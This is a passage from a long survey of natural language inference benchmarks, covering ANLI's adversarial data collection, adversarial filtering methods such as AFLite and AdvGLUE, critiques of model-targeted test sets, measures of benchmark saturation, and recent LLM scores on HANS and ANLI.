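| Average attempts | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In rounds 2 and 3, the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. Without the checkers, about half of the test items would have had labels that other people did not support.

Nie and colleagues took the falling error rate as a sign that the models were improving. The rate rose slightly in round 3, when they added new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia passages it fell again, to 6.9%. Better models are a plausible cause, but the permitted number of attempts also doubled after round 1. This let writers fail more times on passages where they were stuck, which lowers the success rate per hypothesis even against an equally good model.

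The next table gives the original scores. MNLI is there for comparison, and "all" means SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and the three ANLI rounds.

| Model and its NLI training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI (target in round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 (target in round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
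| RoBERTa: the same plus round 2 (target in round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
| BERT: all | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet: all | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa: all | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa: all, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 60.2% |

BERT scored zero in round 1 by design, because the test consists of items that this model got wrong. In rounds 2 and 3, an item had to fool only the copy of RoBERTa that was answering at the time, so RoBERTa could score above zero. It still scored about 20%, well below chance. The copies must have shared most of their weaknesses, and the item writers had found those rather than the quirks of a single training run.

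A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds of ANLI, so the cues it had learned from those datasets were useless there. But the same kind of model reached 43% to 50% when it was also trained on ANLI, which means that ANLI's writers left cues of their own. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa scored less than three points higher when it could also see the passage. Nie and colleagues reasonably concluded that the test was very hard. The results also mean that a score in the forties on those rounds was no evidence of inference, since a system that never read the passage could score nearly as high.

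### Which inferences fooled the models

A challenge set comes with a tag for each weakness it tests, but ANLI's items had to be tagged afterwards for what they required. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had a linguist with ten years' experience tag all 3,200 development items, which took several hundred hours. The scheme has 40 tags under a few broad headings. The linguist applied a tag only when the feature helped to determine the item's label, and an item could have several tags. The *Toolbox Murders* item, for example, is tagged as numerical, as tricky and as reasoning from outside facts.

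| Type | What the reader has to handle | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | facts outside the text, or how plausible an event is | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Basic | negation, "and" and "or", comparisons, word meanings, idioms | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Numerical | quantities, dates, ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Tricky | wordplay, rearranged grammar, what a speaker implies | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
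| Reference | which person or thing a name or pronoun picks out | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |

A second linguist tagged 200 of the items. The two agreed on 92% of decisions about the broad types and 75% of those about the finer tags. Williams and colleagues put chance agreement at 50%, but that is true only for a tag that applies to half of the items. Two people who each applied a tag at random to one item in ten would agree 82% of the time. The broad types are therefore safer to rely on than the finer tags.

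The share of numerical items halved by round 3, and the change in source texts explains more of that shift than any change in the models does. Training the second model on numerical items that fooled the first should stop numbers from working and push writers toward something else. But between rounds 1 and 2, which both drew on Wikipedia, the numerical share fell by only two points, which is within chance on 1,000 items per round. The large drop came with the new texts in round 3. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and about 40% of the Wikipedia items were numerical, compared with 17% of the news items and 4% of the fiction items.

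The group measured difficulty by the average probability that models gave to the correct label. Reference items were hardest across the models, followed by tricky and reasoning items. The RoBERTa from round 3 averaged 0.41 on reference items, 0.45 on both tricky and reasoning items, and 0.52 on numerical items. On round 1 alone, though, the same model did worst on tricky items. Within the reasoning type, the hardest items were those whose plausibility is debatable.

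Some items are tricky only because their labels follow everyday usage rather than strict logic. In one item from round 3, Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The model answered entailment, as a logician would. The writer and both checkers chose contradiction, because "some" suggests "not all" in everyday use.

In 2020, models seemed far from doing well on ANLI. Williams and colleagues cite the finding that GPT-3, then the largest well-known LLM, scored not much above chance on it, and suggest that doing well might require radically new ideas.

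### A target that was supposed to move

Nie and colleagues did not expect any fixed test set to stay hard. They proposed a "moving post", in which researchers would collect a new round of items written to fool the newest models whenever models caught up. Unlike a fixed test, repeated rounds supply new items aimed at the weaknesses that current models still have, and they directly measure how often a motivated person can fool a given model. The rounds also produce training data, and most of the evidence about long runs of rounds concerns their use for training.

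*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of collecting NLI hypotheses: without a model, with a fixed model to fool, and with a model to fool that was retrained after every round. Collection ran for 20 rounds on just ten passages, so that a model could improve quickly. Each method produced 11,000 hypotheses before checking. NLI researchers then wrote about 1,000 test items without using a model. For the first four rounds, collecting without a model gave the best training data. By round 20, a model trained on the retrained-model data made 26% fewer errors than one trained on data collected without a model. Its accuracy was 84.4%, against 93.2% for people.

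The adversarial hypotheses were more varied in vocabulary and more complex in grammar than the ordinary ones, and they had weaker hypothesis-only cues. This is evidence against the common worry that writers who chase a model's failures will produce a narrow and peculiar dataset. But the training benefit did not extend to HANS or MNLI's mismatched items, where models trained on the three kinds of data did about equally well, and no better than the model that Wallace and colleagues had started from.

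Theory also gives reason to doubt that further rounds will keep improving models. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) models a process in which each round trains a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the current data, annotators find items it gets wrong, and those items join the data for the next round. If the starting data resemble the real task closely enough, a majority vote among the first three classifiers has an error rate of the order of ε², or roughly 1% when ε is 10%. In some cases, no number of further rounds reduces the error below that order, because a classifier that learns the new failures can start to fail on items it used to get right. This is a worst-case result, so it is consistent with the gains that Wallace's group saw over 20 rounds, but it means that such gains are not guaranteed.

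Wrong labels make matters worse, because a model that answers a mislabelled item correctly appears to have failed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate items have wrong labels, and that the model gives the true answer to all 20. If it also makes 180 real mistakes, a tenth of its apparent failures are mislabelled items. If a better model makes only 20 real mistakes, half of its apparent failures are mislabelled items. Shirali and colleagues prove that the process concentrates on mislabelled items in this way. ANLI's checkers reduce the problem, but two or three people can share a misreading, and the remaining wrong labels make up a larger share of apparent failures as the target model improves.

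In practice, the benchmark barely changed. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) opened *Dynabench*, a web platform for continuous data collection, and began a fourth NLI round on it that targeted models with two different architectures. When they described the platform, it held 170,294 NLI items, only about 1,000 more than the three released rounds contain. Researchers kept reporting scores on those three rounds, so ANLI results in 2026 still come from items that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa.

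Freezing the rounds changed what the test measures. In the live procedure, writers search for weaknesses in the model under test, whereas a new model tested on the fixed set only has to avoid mistakes that two older architectures made. Developers can also train on the released data. Some items are now out of date. The two *Toolbox Murders* films are 48 and 22 years old in 2026, so a model that works from today's date should reject the hypothesis, but its answer would be scored as wrong.

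### Filtering and altering items automatically

Human writers are slow and expensive, and programs can do part of their work. Adversarial filtering deletes the items in an existing dataset that are easy for a model. The "hard" part of SNLI is a simple example that uses a hypothesis-only classifier as the filter. AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, uses a stronger filter. It fine-tunes a model such as RoBERTa on a small sample of the data, then uses that model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers. It trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists, tests each classifier on the items left out, and deletes the items whose labels the classifiers predict most reliably. It then repeats the process on the remaining items.

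AFLite kept 182,000 of about 550,000 pairs in SNLI, and accuracy dropped from 92% to 62%. At least some of the removed pairs contained shortcuts. On the HANS subsequence items that are not entailed, a RoBERTa model trained on the filtered pairs scored 46%, compared with 28% for one trained on all of SNLI, although AFLite was not given any information about word overlap.

A program can also rewrite items until the model fails. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attacks of this kind to several language tasks, including MNLI, and called the result AdvGLUE. A typical word-level attack finds the words that most influence the model's answer, then replaces them with misspellings ("fo01ish" for "foolish") or near-synonyms until the answer changes. They ran the attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models, and kept an altered item only if it fooled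 all three. They also rejected word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words.

When five people labelled each altered item for AdvGLUE, only about 10% of the items got four votes for the original label. The rest had changed in meaning or confused people as well as models. The surviving word-level items make up just under half of AdvGLUE's 1,864 MNLI items. The others include sentences with distracting additions, numerical stress-test items and 193 items from ANLI, so AdvGLUE scores partly reflect performance on ANLI.

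### Hard for one model

All these methods select test items that a model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that this is the wrong basis for comparing models. They accept that ordinary benchmarks had stopped being informative, but argue that a good benchmark should cover the whole task, have reliable labels, contain enough items to detect real differences, and discourage harmful social biases. Selecting items by a model's errors guarantees none of these, and it rewards later models as much for being different from the target model as for being better.

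For example, a test that targets model A might consist of the 100 items, out of 1,000 candidates, that A gets wrong.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors shared with A | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 100 | 60 | 90% | 40% |
| C | 150 | 30 | 85% | 70% |

C is the worst of the three models but scores highest on the test, because 120 of its errors are on items that the selection removed. A developer could aim for this result, for instance by pretraining a model on text that was not in the target's training data. Bowman and Dahl also point out that the selection reduces coverage. If A handles negation well, few negation items remain in the test, and a later model that has trouble with negation loses almost no points for it.

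ANLI's own figures include a mild case of a model ranking lower on test sets written to fool it. When both models are trained only on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa beats BERT on those two datasets and scores 48% to BERT's 0% on the round written to fool BERT. But BERT leads by 3.5 and 6.7 points on the two rounds written to fool RoBERTa. That lead disappears when both models are trained on all the data. With the same full training, XLNet, which was never a target, beats RoBERTa on both of those rounds, though its lead on round 2 is less than two points and could be due to chance.

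In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues studied this effect by varying only the target model. They adapted AFLite to filter only the evaluation items, ran it on SNLI, MNLI and two question-answering sets with each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, and scored separately fine-tuned versions of all 18 on every filtered set.

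Stronger adversaries produced tests that were harder for nearly every model, so the difficulty was not purely specific to the adversary. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on full MNLI, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary. However, the models' ranking changed with the adversary. A model almost always dropped several places, and never rose, when the adversary was built on the same pretrained network.

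Phang and colleagues also offer an explanation for the unstable ranking that doesn't depend on bias in the filter. When the strongest filters leave every model scoring between about 35% and 45%, a handful of items can change the ranking. The filtered set is still unreliable for comparing models, though, and this explanation doesn't account for why the drop so consistently affected models related to the adversary.

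The group also looked at the five labels that crowdworkers had given each SNLI and MNLI evaluation item. Workers had agreed less on the items that survived filtering by stronger adversaries. Such items may be subtle, ambiguous or mislabelled, and simple accuracy does not distinguish between these cases. A ranking on the filtered set therefore depends on the labels that people disputed most.

It is less certain whether items people write to fool a model distort rankings as much as filtered items do. Phang's group trained models on only SNLI and MNLI, then tested them on ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored about at chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large, the target model, scored markedly below chance. This fits the pattern from the filtering experiments, but ANLI has only two target models, and neither was among the strong adversaries that had distorted the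 rankings most.

### The reply from the defenders of dynamic collection

Kiela and colleagues, who include several of ANLI's creators, concede that adversarial items can be unnatural, that a dataset can depend too heavily on the model it targets, and that nobody can put a future model into the loop. To reduce dependence on one target, they propose targeting many architectures at once. ANLI's later rounds used several copies of RoBERTa, which protects against the accidents of one training run but not against weaknesses that all RoBERTas share. Kiela and colleagues assume that if current models are good enough, items that fool a varied group of them probably lie near the true boundaries between the labels, where later models will have difficulty too. They admit that they can't guarantee this.

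They recommend testing on every round so far, together with good static test sets, much as programmers keep their old software tests when they write new ones. This answers the objection about lost skills, provided that people report the other scores. It also makes the adversarial set only one part of the benchmark. They also defend the cost. An ANLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for a validated SNLI item and $0.64 for an MNLI item, but they thought ANLI could turn out to be cheap if it lasted longer as a test.

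Kiela's group disagrees more deeply with Bowman and Dahl about what to measure. The group considers the worst case more interesting than average performance, because people will try to make a system in critical use fail. Test items don't need to be representative for that purpose. But the worst case for RoBERTa is not the worst case for its successors, so the argument supports searching for failures in each new model much more than reusing a fixed set of old ones.

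Bowman and Dahl themselves suggest occasional competitions to compare how hard it is to find valid items that fool each of several systems, alongside an ordinary benchmark for everyday use. Every system would then face writers looking for its own weaknesses, so model C in the example above would gain nothing from making unusual mistakes. The verified error rate in ANLI is already a measure of this kind. A fair comparison, though, would require equally skilled writers, the same sort of passages and the same number of attempts for every system, and ANLI's three rounds differ in both passages and attempts.

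## What saturation means and which test sets have reached it

People who call a test saturated may mean that scores are close to 100%, that they are close to human scores, or that the test no longer separates the models being compared. One can be true without the others. A test with several thousand independent items easily separates a model that scores 98% from one that scores 99% and makes half as many errors, even though both are close to 100%. A model can match the average person while a better model scores well above both. Models can also be inseparable when their scores are low. In 2019, three of the four systems that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS scored 50%, 50% and 51%.

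### A definition and an index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the top-performing models. The top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable and must also be approaching the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, the benchmark has "stagnated", and a new kind of model may spread them out again. The definition does not depend on human performance. Good human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and models can still differ from one another after they have all passed the human score.

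To measure saturation, they take the scores of the five best models, written as proportions from s₁ (the best) to s₅, and compare the gap between the first and the fifth with the gap that chance could produce:

- gap = s₁ − s₅
- standard error of the gap = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m]
- saturation index = exp[−(gap ÷ standard error)²]

The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and near 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high". The number *m* represents the size of the test. It would ordinarily be the number of items, *n*, but their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would then almost never count as saturated. They therefore set *m* to *n*^α with α = 0.5, which is the square root of *n*.

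That choice matters a great deal. Suppose that the best model scores 95% on a test of 1,200 items and the fifth-best scores 93%.

| α | *m* | Standard error of the gap | Index | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1.0 points | 0.01 | low |
| 0.5 | 35 | 5.7 points | 0.88 | high |
| 0 | 1 | 34 points | 1.00 | very high |

The group's own checks support this. Changing α barely affects how the benchmarks rank (the rank correlations are 0.88 and 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same band when α goes from 0.5 to 1, and 23% when it goes to 0. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks but poor for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

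The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling. For the three HANS systems at 50% and 51%, the formula gives 0.97, which indicates very high saturation even though all three were failing the test. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low.

Of the 60 text benchmarks examined, 29 had a high or very high saturation index, and 14 of those were in the top band. Saturation was somewhat more common among old benchmarks. It affected 54.5% of those released more than 60 months earlier and 42.9% of those from the past 24 months, but the trend was not statistically significant. Neither keeping the test data private nor building items from templates made a detectable difference, though only four benchmarks kept their data private. Larger test sets had lower indices, partly because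 the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as *n* grows. HANS, the stress tests and ANLI all belong to the oldest age group, where about half of the benchmarks are saturated, so their age is little help in judging whether any of them is saturated.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, use a cruder rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80% on it. By that rule, 27 of the 52 benchmarks they studied were saturated. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for the ceiling or the spread between models, so a test on which one model scores 90% and the next 74% counts as saturated.

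### How precisely a score is known

If a model answers *n* independent items and gets a proportion *p* right, the standard error of its score is √[p(1 − p)/n], and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. At 95% accuracy on 1,200 items, the size of ANLI's round 3 test set, the interval extends 1.2 points either way. A gap of less than about two points between two models near that level could be due to chance.

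Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same items, because the items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose one makes 60 errors on the 1,200 items and the other makes 78, for accuracies of 95% and 93.5%. If they disagree on only 30 items and the better model is right on 24 of them, the difference of 18 is more than three times its standard error, which is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements. If they disagree on 120 items and the better model is right on 69, the difference is still 18 but could be due to chance. Published accuracy tables don't show how often two models disagree, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

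The 30,000 items in HANS come from 30 templates with 1,000 items each, and a model that misreads one sentence of the form "The lawyer by the actor ran" will probably misread many of the others. A score of 95% is therefore probably less precise than it would be with 30,000 independent items, which would make it accurate to a quarter of a point. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same template. The variance of its average over one template is then 1 + 999*r* times what it would be for independent items, so the whole set is equivalent to 30,000/(1 + 999*r*) independent items.

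| Correlation within templates | Equivalent independent items | 95% interval around a score of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | ± 0.2 points |
| 0.01 | 2,730 | ± 0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 297 | ± 2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 60 | ± 5.5 points |
| 1 | 30 | ± 7.8 points |

High correlations are plausible. A model that got every example right in 28 templates, half in another and none in the last would score 95%, and *r* would be about 0.8. The BERT model that McCoy's group first tested scored 0% on one construction and 39% on another.

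With 1,000 items per construction, HANS measures a model's accuracy on these 30 constructions precisely. But researchers usually cite it as evidence of how a model handles English grammar in general. For that purpose, the 30 templates are a small sample of the constructions where word overlap is misleading, and adding more names and verbs to the same templates would not enlarge that sample.

The square-root rule of Akhtar and colleagues happens to give a sensible *m* for HANS, 173, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.17. For round 3 of ANLI, where people wrote each hypothesis separately, the same rule reduces 1,200 items to 35, which is far too low.

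### The scores on record

Most of the recent scores on these tests come from a few academic studies. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assembled a collection called Shortcut Suite and ran eight LLMs on it, later adding two versions of Llama 3. It includes 3,000 HANS items for each of the three heuristics, balanced across labels and templates. Other parts add material to 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, much as the stress tests of Naik and colleagues do.

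Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, asked whether NLI datasets could still be used to tell LLMs apart. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three sizes of Mistral. All were base models, which haven't had the later training that turns an LLM into an assistant. Each prompt contained between zero and several solved examples, then a new item with lettered options, and the model's answer was the letter it gave the highest probability. The five datasets were SNLI, MNLI, HANS, the development set of ANLI's round 3, and αNLI, in which the model picks which of two events better explains what happened between two observations.

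In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran eight LLMs on ANLI, using a single prompt to ask for a one-word answer on whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) used the third round of ANLI in *The ROI of Small Examples* to study whether a few long examples or many short ones make the better prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports results on both HANS and ANLI for an older LLM with 530 billion parameters.

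| Test | Date | System | Prompt or training | Items | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, entailed / not entailed | 2019 | BERT | trained on MNLI | 30,000 | 97% / 12% | McCoy and colleagues |
| | 2024 | Llama 3 70B | instruction only | 9,000 | 92.6% / 49.3% | Yuan and colleagues |
| | 2024 | GPT-4 | instruction only | 9,000 | 96.4% / 84.5% | Yuan and colleagues |
| HANS, both labels together | 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | no examples; several examples | – | 51.6%; 73.2% | *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* |
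| | 2025 | GPT-4o | prompted | – | 82% | Min and colleagues |
| | 2026 | BERT; RoBERTa | trained on MNLI | – | 52.4%; 74.5% | *UNMASK* |
| Negation stress test | 2018 | six systems | trained on MNLI | MNLI development set | 40–52% | Naik and colleagues |
| Negation set modelled on it | 2024 | GPT-4 | instruction only | 3,000 | 54.3% | Yuan and colleagues |
| SNLI, hard part | 2018 | best of three systems | trained on SNLI | a third of the test set | 72.7% | Gururangan and colleagues |
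| ANLI rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | 2019 | RoBERTa | trained on ANLI and other NLI data | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,200 | 73.8% / 48.9% / 44.4% | Nie and colleagues |
| | Nov 2026 | OLMo 3 32B | five examples | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,200 | 75.0% / 64.4% / 60.8% | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| ANLI round 3 only | 2024 | best of six base models | several examples | 1,200 (development set) | no higher than 70% | Madaan and colleagues |
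| | Nov 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | 24 examples | – | 66.8 (macro-F1) | Perez and colleagues |
| ANLI, average of rounds | Nov 2026 | Grok 4.7 | instruction only, reasons first | first 400 per task | 77.9% | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |

The HANS figure for each label is an average over the three heuristics. Macro-F1 is similar to accuracy, but it gives the three labels equal weight and falls both when a model misses a label and when it applies one wrongly. The OLMo 3 scores include a correction for the model's bias towards one answer word.

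### GPT-4 on HANS

No system in the table is near 100% on all of HANS. GPT-4 comes closest, and Yuan and colleagues tested it with four prompts. The first gave only the instruction. The second added three solved examples from MNLI, the third asked for a step-by-step analysis before the answer, and the fourth combined the two, using analyses GPT-4 wrote for the examples.

| Prompt | Entailed, average | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All of HANS | Ordinary MNLI |
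|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| instruction only | 96.4% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 90% | 85.6% |
| three examples | 94.0% | 99.3% | 71.3% | 92.0% | 91% | 83.9% |
| step by step | 96.0% | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% | 91% | 81.3% |
| examples and steps | 95.1% | 100.0% | 66.0% | 88.0% | 90% | 83.0% |

Asking GPT-4 for steps raised its score by 14 points on the non-entailed constituent items and lowered it by 12 on the non-entailed subsequence items. Its overall score hardly changed, so that figure alone would not reveal these effects. Each of these categories has only five templates, so one construction can account for 20 points. A model that handled four constructions perfectly and always failed the fifth would score 80.0%, which is what GPT-4 scored on the non-entailed constituent items with the plain instruction. The published averages don't show whether GPT-4 failed in this way.

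An LLM can write out its reasoning steps and still misread the grammar. Yuan's group analysed one LLM's response to the premise "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor." The model restated the premise accurately, then wrongly inferred that the judge knew the lawyer, and answered "entailment".

The overlap items are the part of HANS closest to saturation. On the non-entailed ones, Gemini-Pro scored 97.7%, Llama 3 70B 96.8% and Mistral-7B 96.2%, all with the instruction alone, so GPT-4's 100% is barely above the score of Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. But Mistral-7B got only 53.9% of the entailed overlap items right. It scored well on the others largely because it was biased against answering "entailment". When both labels count equally, the scores spread out again, with GPT-4 at 98%, Llama 3 70B at 96%, Gemini-Pro at 90% and Mistral-7B at 75%.

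The opposite bias is more common. With three MNLI examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B answered "entailment" to every HANS item, so it scored 100% on the entailed half and 0% on the non-entailed half. The same kind of prompt cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailed overlap items from 83.8% to 38.7%, while examples drawn from the shortcut sets raised it to 90.3%. A few solved examples can evidently give a model the biases of a dataset it was not trained on, or counteract those biases. A HANS score for a prompted LLM therefore means little unless the prompt is reported with it.

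Overall scores on HANS still varied widely among the LLMs of 2024. With the plain instruction, GPT-4 scored 90%, Gemini-Pro 74%, Llama 3 70B 71% and GPT-3.5 63%. HANS would count as saturated under Deveci and Ataman's 80% rule, but not under a definition based on whether a test set still separates models. Nobody seems to have published HANS scores for the best models of 2026, so it is unclear whether it separates them.

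### The stress tests and the hard part of SNLI

There is less evidence on the stress tests. Yuan's group made a negation set by adding one of six phrases, such as "and green is not red", to each MNLI hypothesis. GPT-4's score fell from 85.6% on the unaltered pairs to 54.3% on this set. Adding phrases like "and red is red" five times at various positions lowered it less, to 67.4%. The systems of 2018 had mostly responded to added negations with false "neutral" answers, but GPT-4 gave more "contradiction" answers, as a model would if it treated "not" as a sign of contradiction.

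Some of the drop may come from the test itself. One of the six phrases, "and history never change", is not a logical truth, and "and nothing comes from nothing" is at least debatable. A strict reader could reasonably answer "neutral" where the original label was entailment. That would affect about a third of the items with either phrase, or some 11% of the set, which is too few to explain all of GPT-4's 31-point drop. GPT-4 reached 67.3% when the prompt included both examples and steps. These figures come from adapted sets, not the original stress tests, but they don't suggest that GPT-4 was close to a ceiling.

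Few scores have been published on the hard part of SNLI since the first ones. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) uses the split to measure how much RoBERTa relies on the hypothesis alone, replacing every premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa still scored 23.3 points higher on the easy items than on the hard ones, where it fell below chance. Because the premises were replaced, this result can't be compared with the 72.7% from 2018.

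Newer systems' scores on the full test set give a lower limit for their accuracy on the hard items. The small LLM that Boufouss and colleagues fine-tuned on SNLI got about 91.6% of the full test right, and the hard items make up about a third of it. Even if all the model's errors were on hard items, it would have answered about 75% of them correctly. Its true accuracy on them could be anywhere from that figure upwards, so we can't tell whether the hard part is saturated.

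### ANLI still separates models

Published scores on ANLI still vary widely, about seven years after workers wrote its first hypotheses. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight LLMs with the same prompt, and each model's average over the three rounds was as follows.

| Model | ANLI average |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
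| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% |

The best and fifth-best models differ by more than 16 points. If every model had answered all 3,200 test items, the saturation index would be about 0.03. Grok answered far fewer, but counting only 400 items for each model still gives an index of 0.27, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as low. The 2.7-point gap between the top two models, Grok and Qwen, could be due to chance because Grok's sample is smaller, so the results do not establish that the reasoning model is better.

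Averages over the rounds also hide how uneven ANLI has become. OLMo 3 32B, an LLM with no training on the task, scored 74.0% on round 1 without examples and after the correction for its preferred answer. The RoBERTa trained on ANLI scored 73.5% on that round in the same study, its best result of the three. OLMo scored only 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3, but led RoBERTa by 12 and 11 points.

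Round 3 has the lowest scores of the three. Madaan and colleagues found that the largest Llama and Mistral models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT but did not exceed 70%, whereas the best models reached 80–90% on some of the other datasets. Perez and colleagues tested six open models with about 4 to 30 billion parameters, which had macro-F1 scores between 45.5 and 61.5 with no examples. The best prompt for each model added between 2 and 7 points, though these gains are probably a little too large because they chose the prompts by their results on the test. Prompting differences of this size also exceed the gap between Grok and Qwen, which is another reason not to treat that gap as meaningful.

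None of these figures supports calling ANLI solved. It is unclear how much room for improvement remains, because some items have wrong or disputed labels and the highest attainable score is below 100%. For example, *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) reports that three GPT-5.6 models scored 68–72% on a loosely filtered set of MNLI items and 98–100% on the items with the strongest annotator agreement.

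### The same test for weaker models

Saturation depends on which models are being compared, so a test that no longer separates the strongest models can still be informative about others. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them along the way. The 70-billion-parameter model passed a fine-tuned BERT on ANLI after about 500 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model was still at chance on HANS, MNLI and SNLI at the end, although the finished Llama of that size, which had far more training, does better.

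They also measured how steadily the scores rose, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when every checkpoint beats the one before. For HANS, it was 0.57 with the larger model and 0.32 with the smaller one. A developer could use HANS to check whether a large model is learning over a long run, but with a small model, HANS would often rank two checkpoints taken close together in the wrong order.

Fine-tuned encoders are the clearest case. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava tried to find and remove the shortcuts of encoders trained on MNLI without specifying those shortcuts in advance. An LLM read training pairs with the labels hidden and proposed surface patterns, each written as a small test that can be run automatically on any pair. The researchers kept ten patterns whose link with a label held up in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edited each pattern out of a sample of items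 while preserving the relation between premise and hypothesis, and a second LLM checked the edits. The researchers measured whether the encoder became less confident in the label that the pattern suggests. By this measure, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The patterns included three forms of word overlap, the weakness that HANS was built to expose.

They next retrained the encoders in several ways that make these patterns less useful. The best method for HANS pairs the encoder with a simple classifier that uses only the patterns, and gives more weight to training pairs that contradict them. It raised BERT from 52.4% to 65.0%, with a spread of more than four points between training runs, and lowered MNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. These four systems have clearly different HANS scores, and all have plenty of room to improve.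 A slightly simpler version of the method left both encoders between 23% and 32% on the three rounds of ANLI, below the one-third accuracy expected from guessing.

### Why the newest models have no scores

No frontier reasoning model of 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published score on HANS, the original stress tests or the hard part of SNLI. The highest recent figure for ANLI is Grok 4.7's average, which comes from a third party. The closest thing to a dedicated attempt is *Pushing the boundary on NLI* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to reason before labelling a pair. The largest beat the best published results on 7 of 11 adversarial NLI sets, so specialised training still raised scores in 2025, but these are not the general models that most people use.

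Developers rarely report NLI results when they release an LLM. Madaan and colleagues name GPT-3 as the only major release to have included them, with low scores on part of ANLI. But Megatron-Turing NLG's developers also reported them, and the model scored low too, with 36.6% on ANLI's round 2 with no examples in the prompt and 39.6% with several.

Deveci and Ataman observed that once models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do well on a benchmark, the company's later releases generally report it less often or drop it. This may explain why MNLI disappeared, since encoders had reached about 90% on it by 2019. It does not explain why developers abandoned ANLI while LLMs were still close to chance on it. A more likely reason is that their interests changed. After 2023 the three companies adopted many new tests of mathematics, programming and tool use, but none of reading comprehension or commonsense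 reasoning. Deveci and Ataman suggest that commercial uses helped shape that choice.

Testing hosted models is fairly cheap. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis spent $126 on all their queries, which covered several datasets, many altered versions of each, and the writing of new test items.

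## The highest score the labels allow

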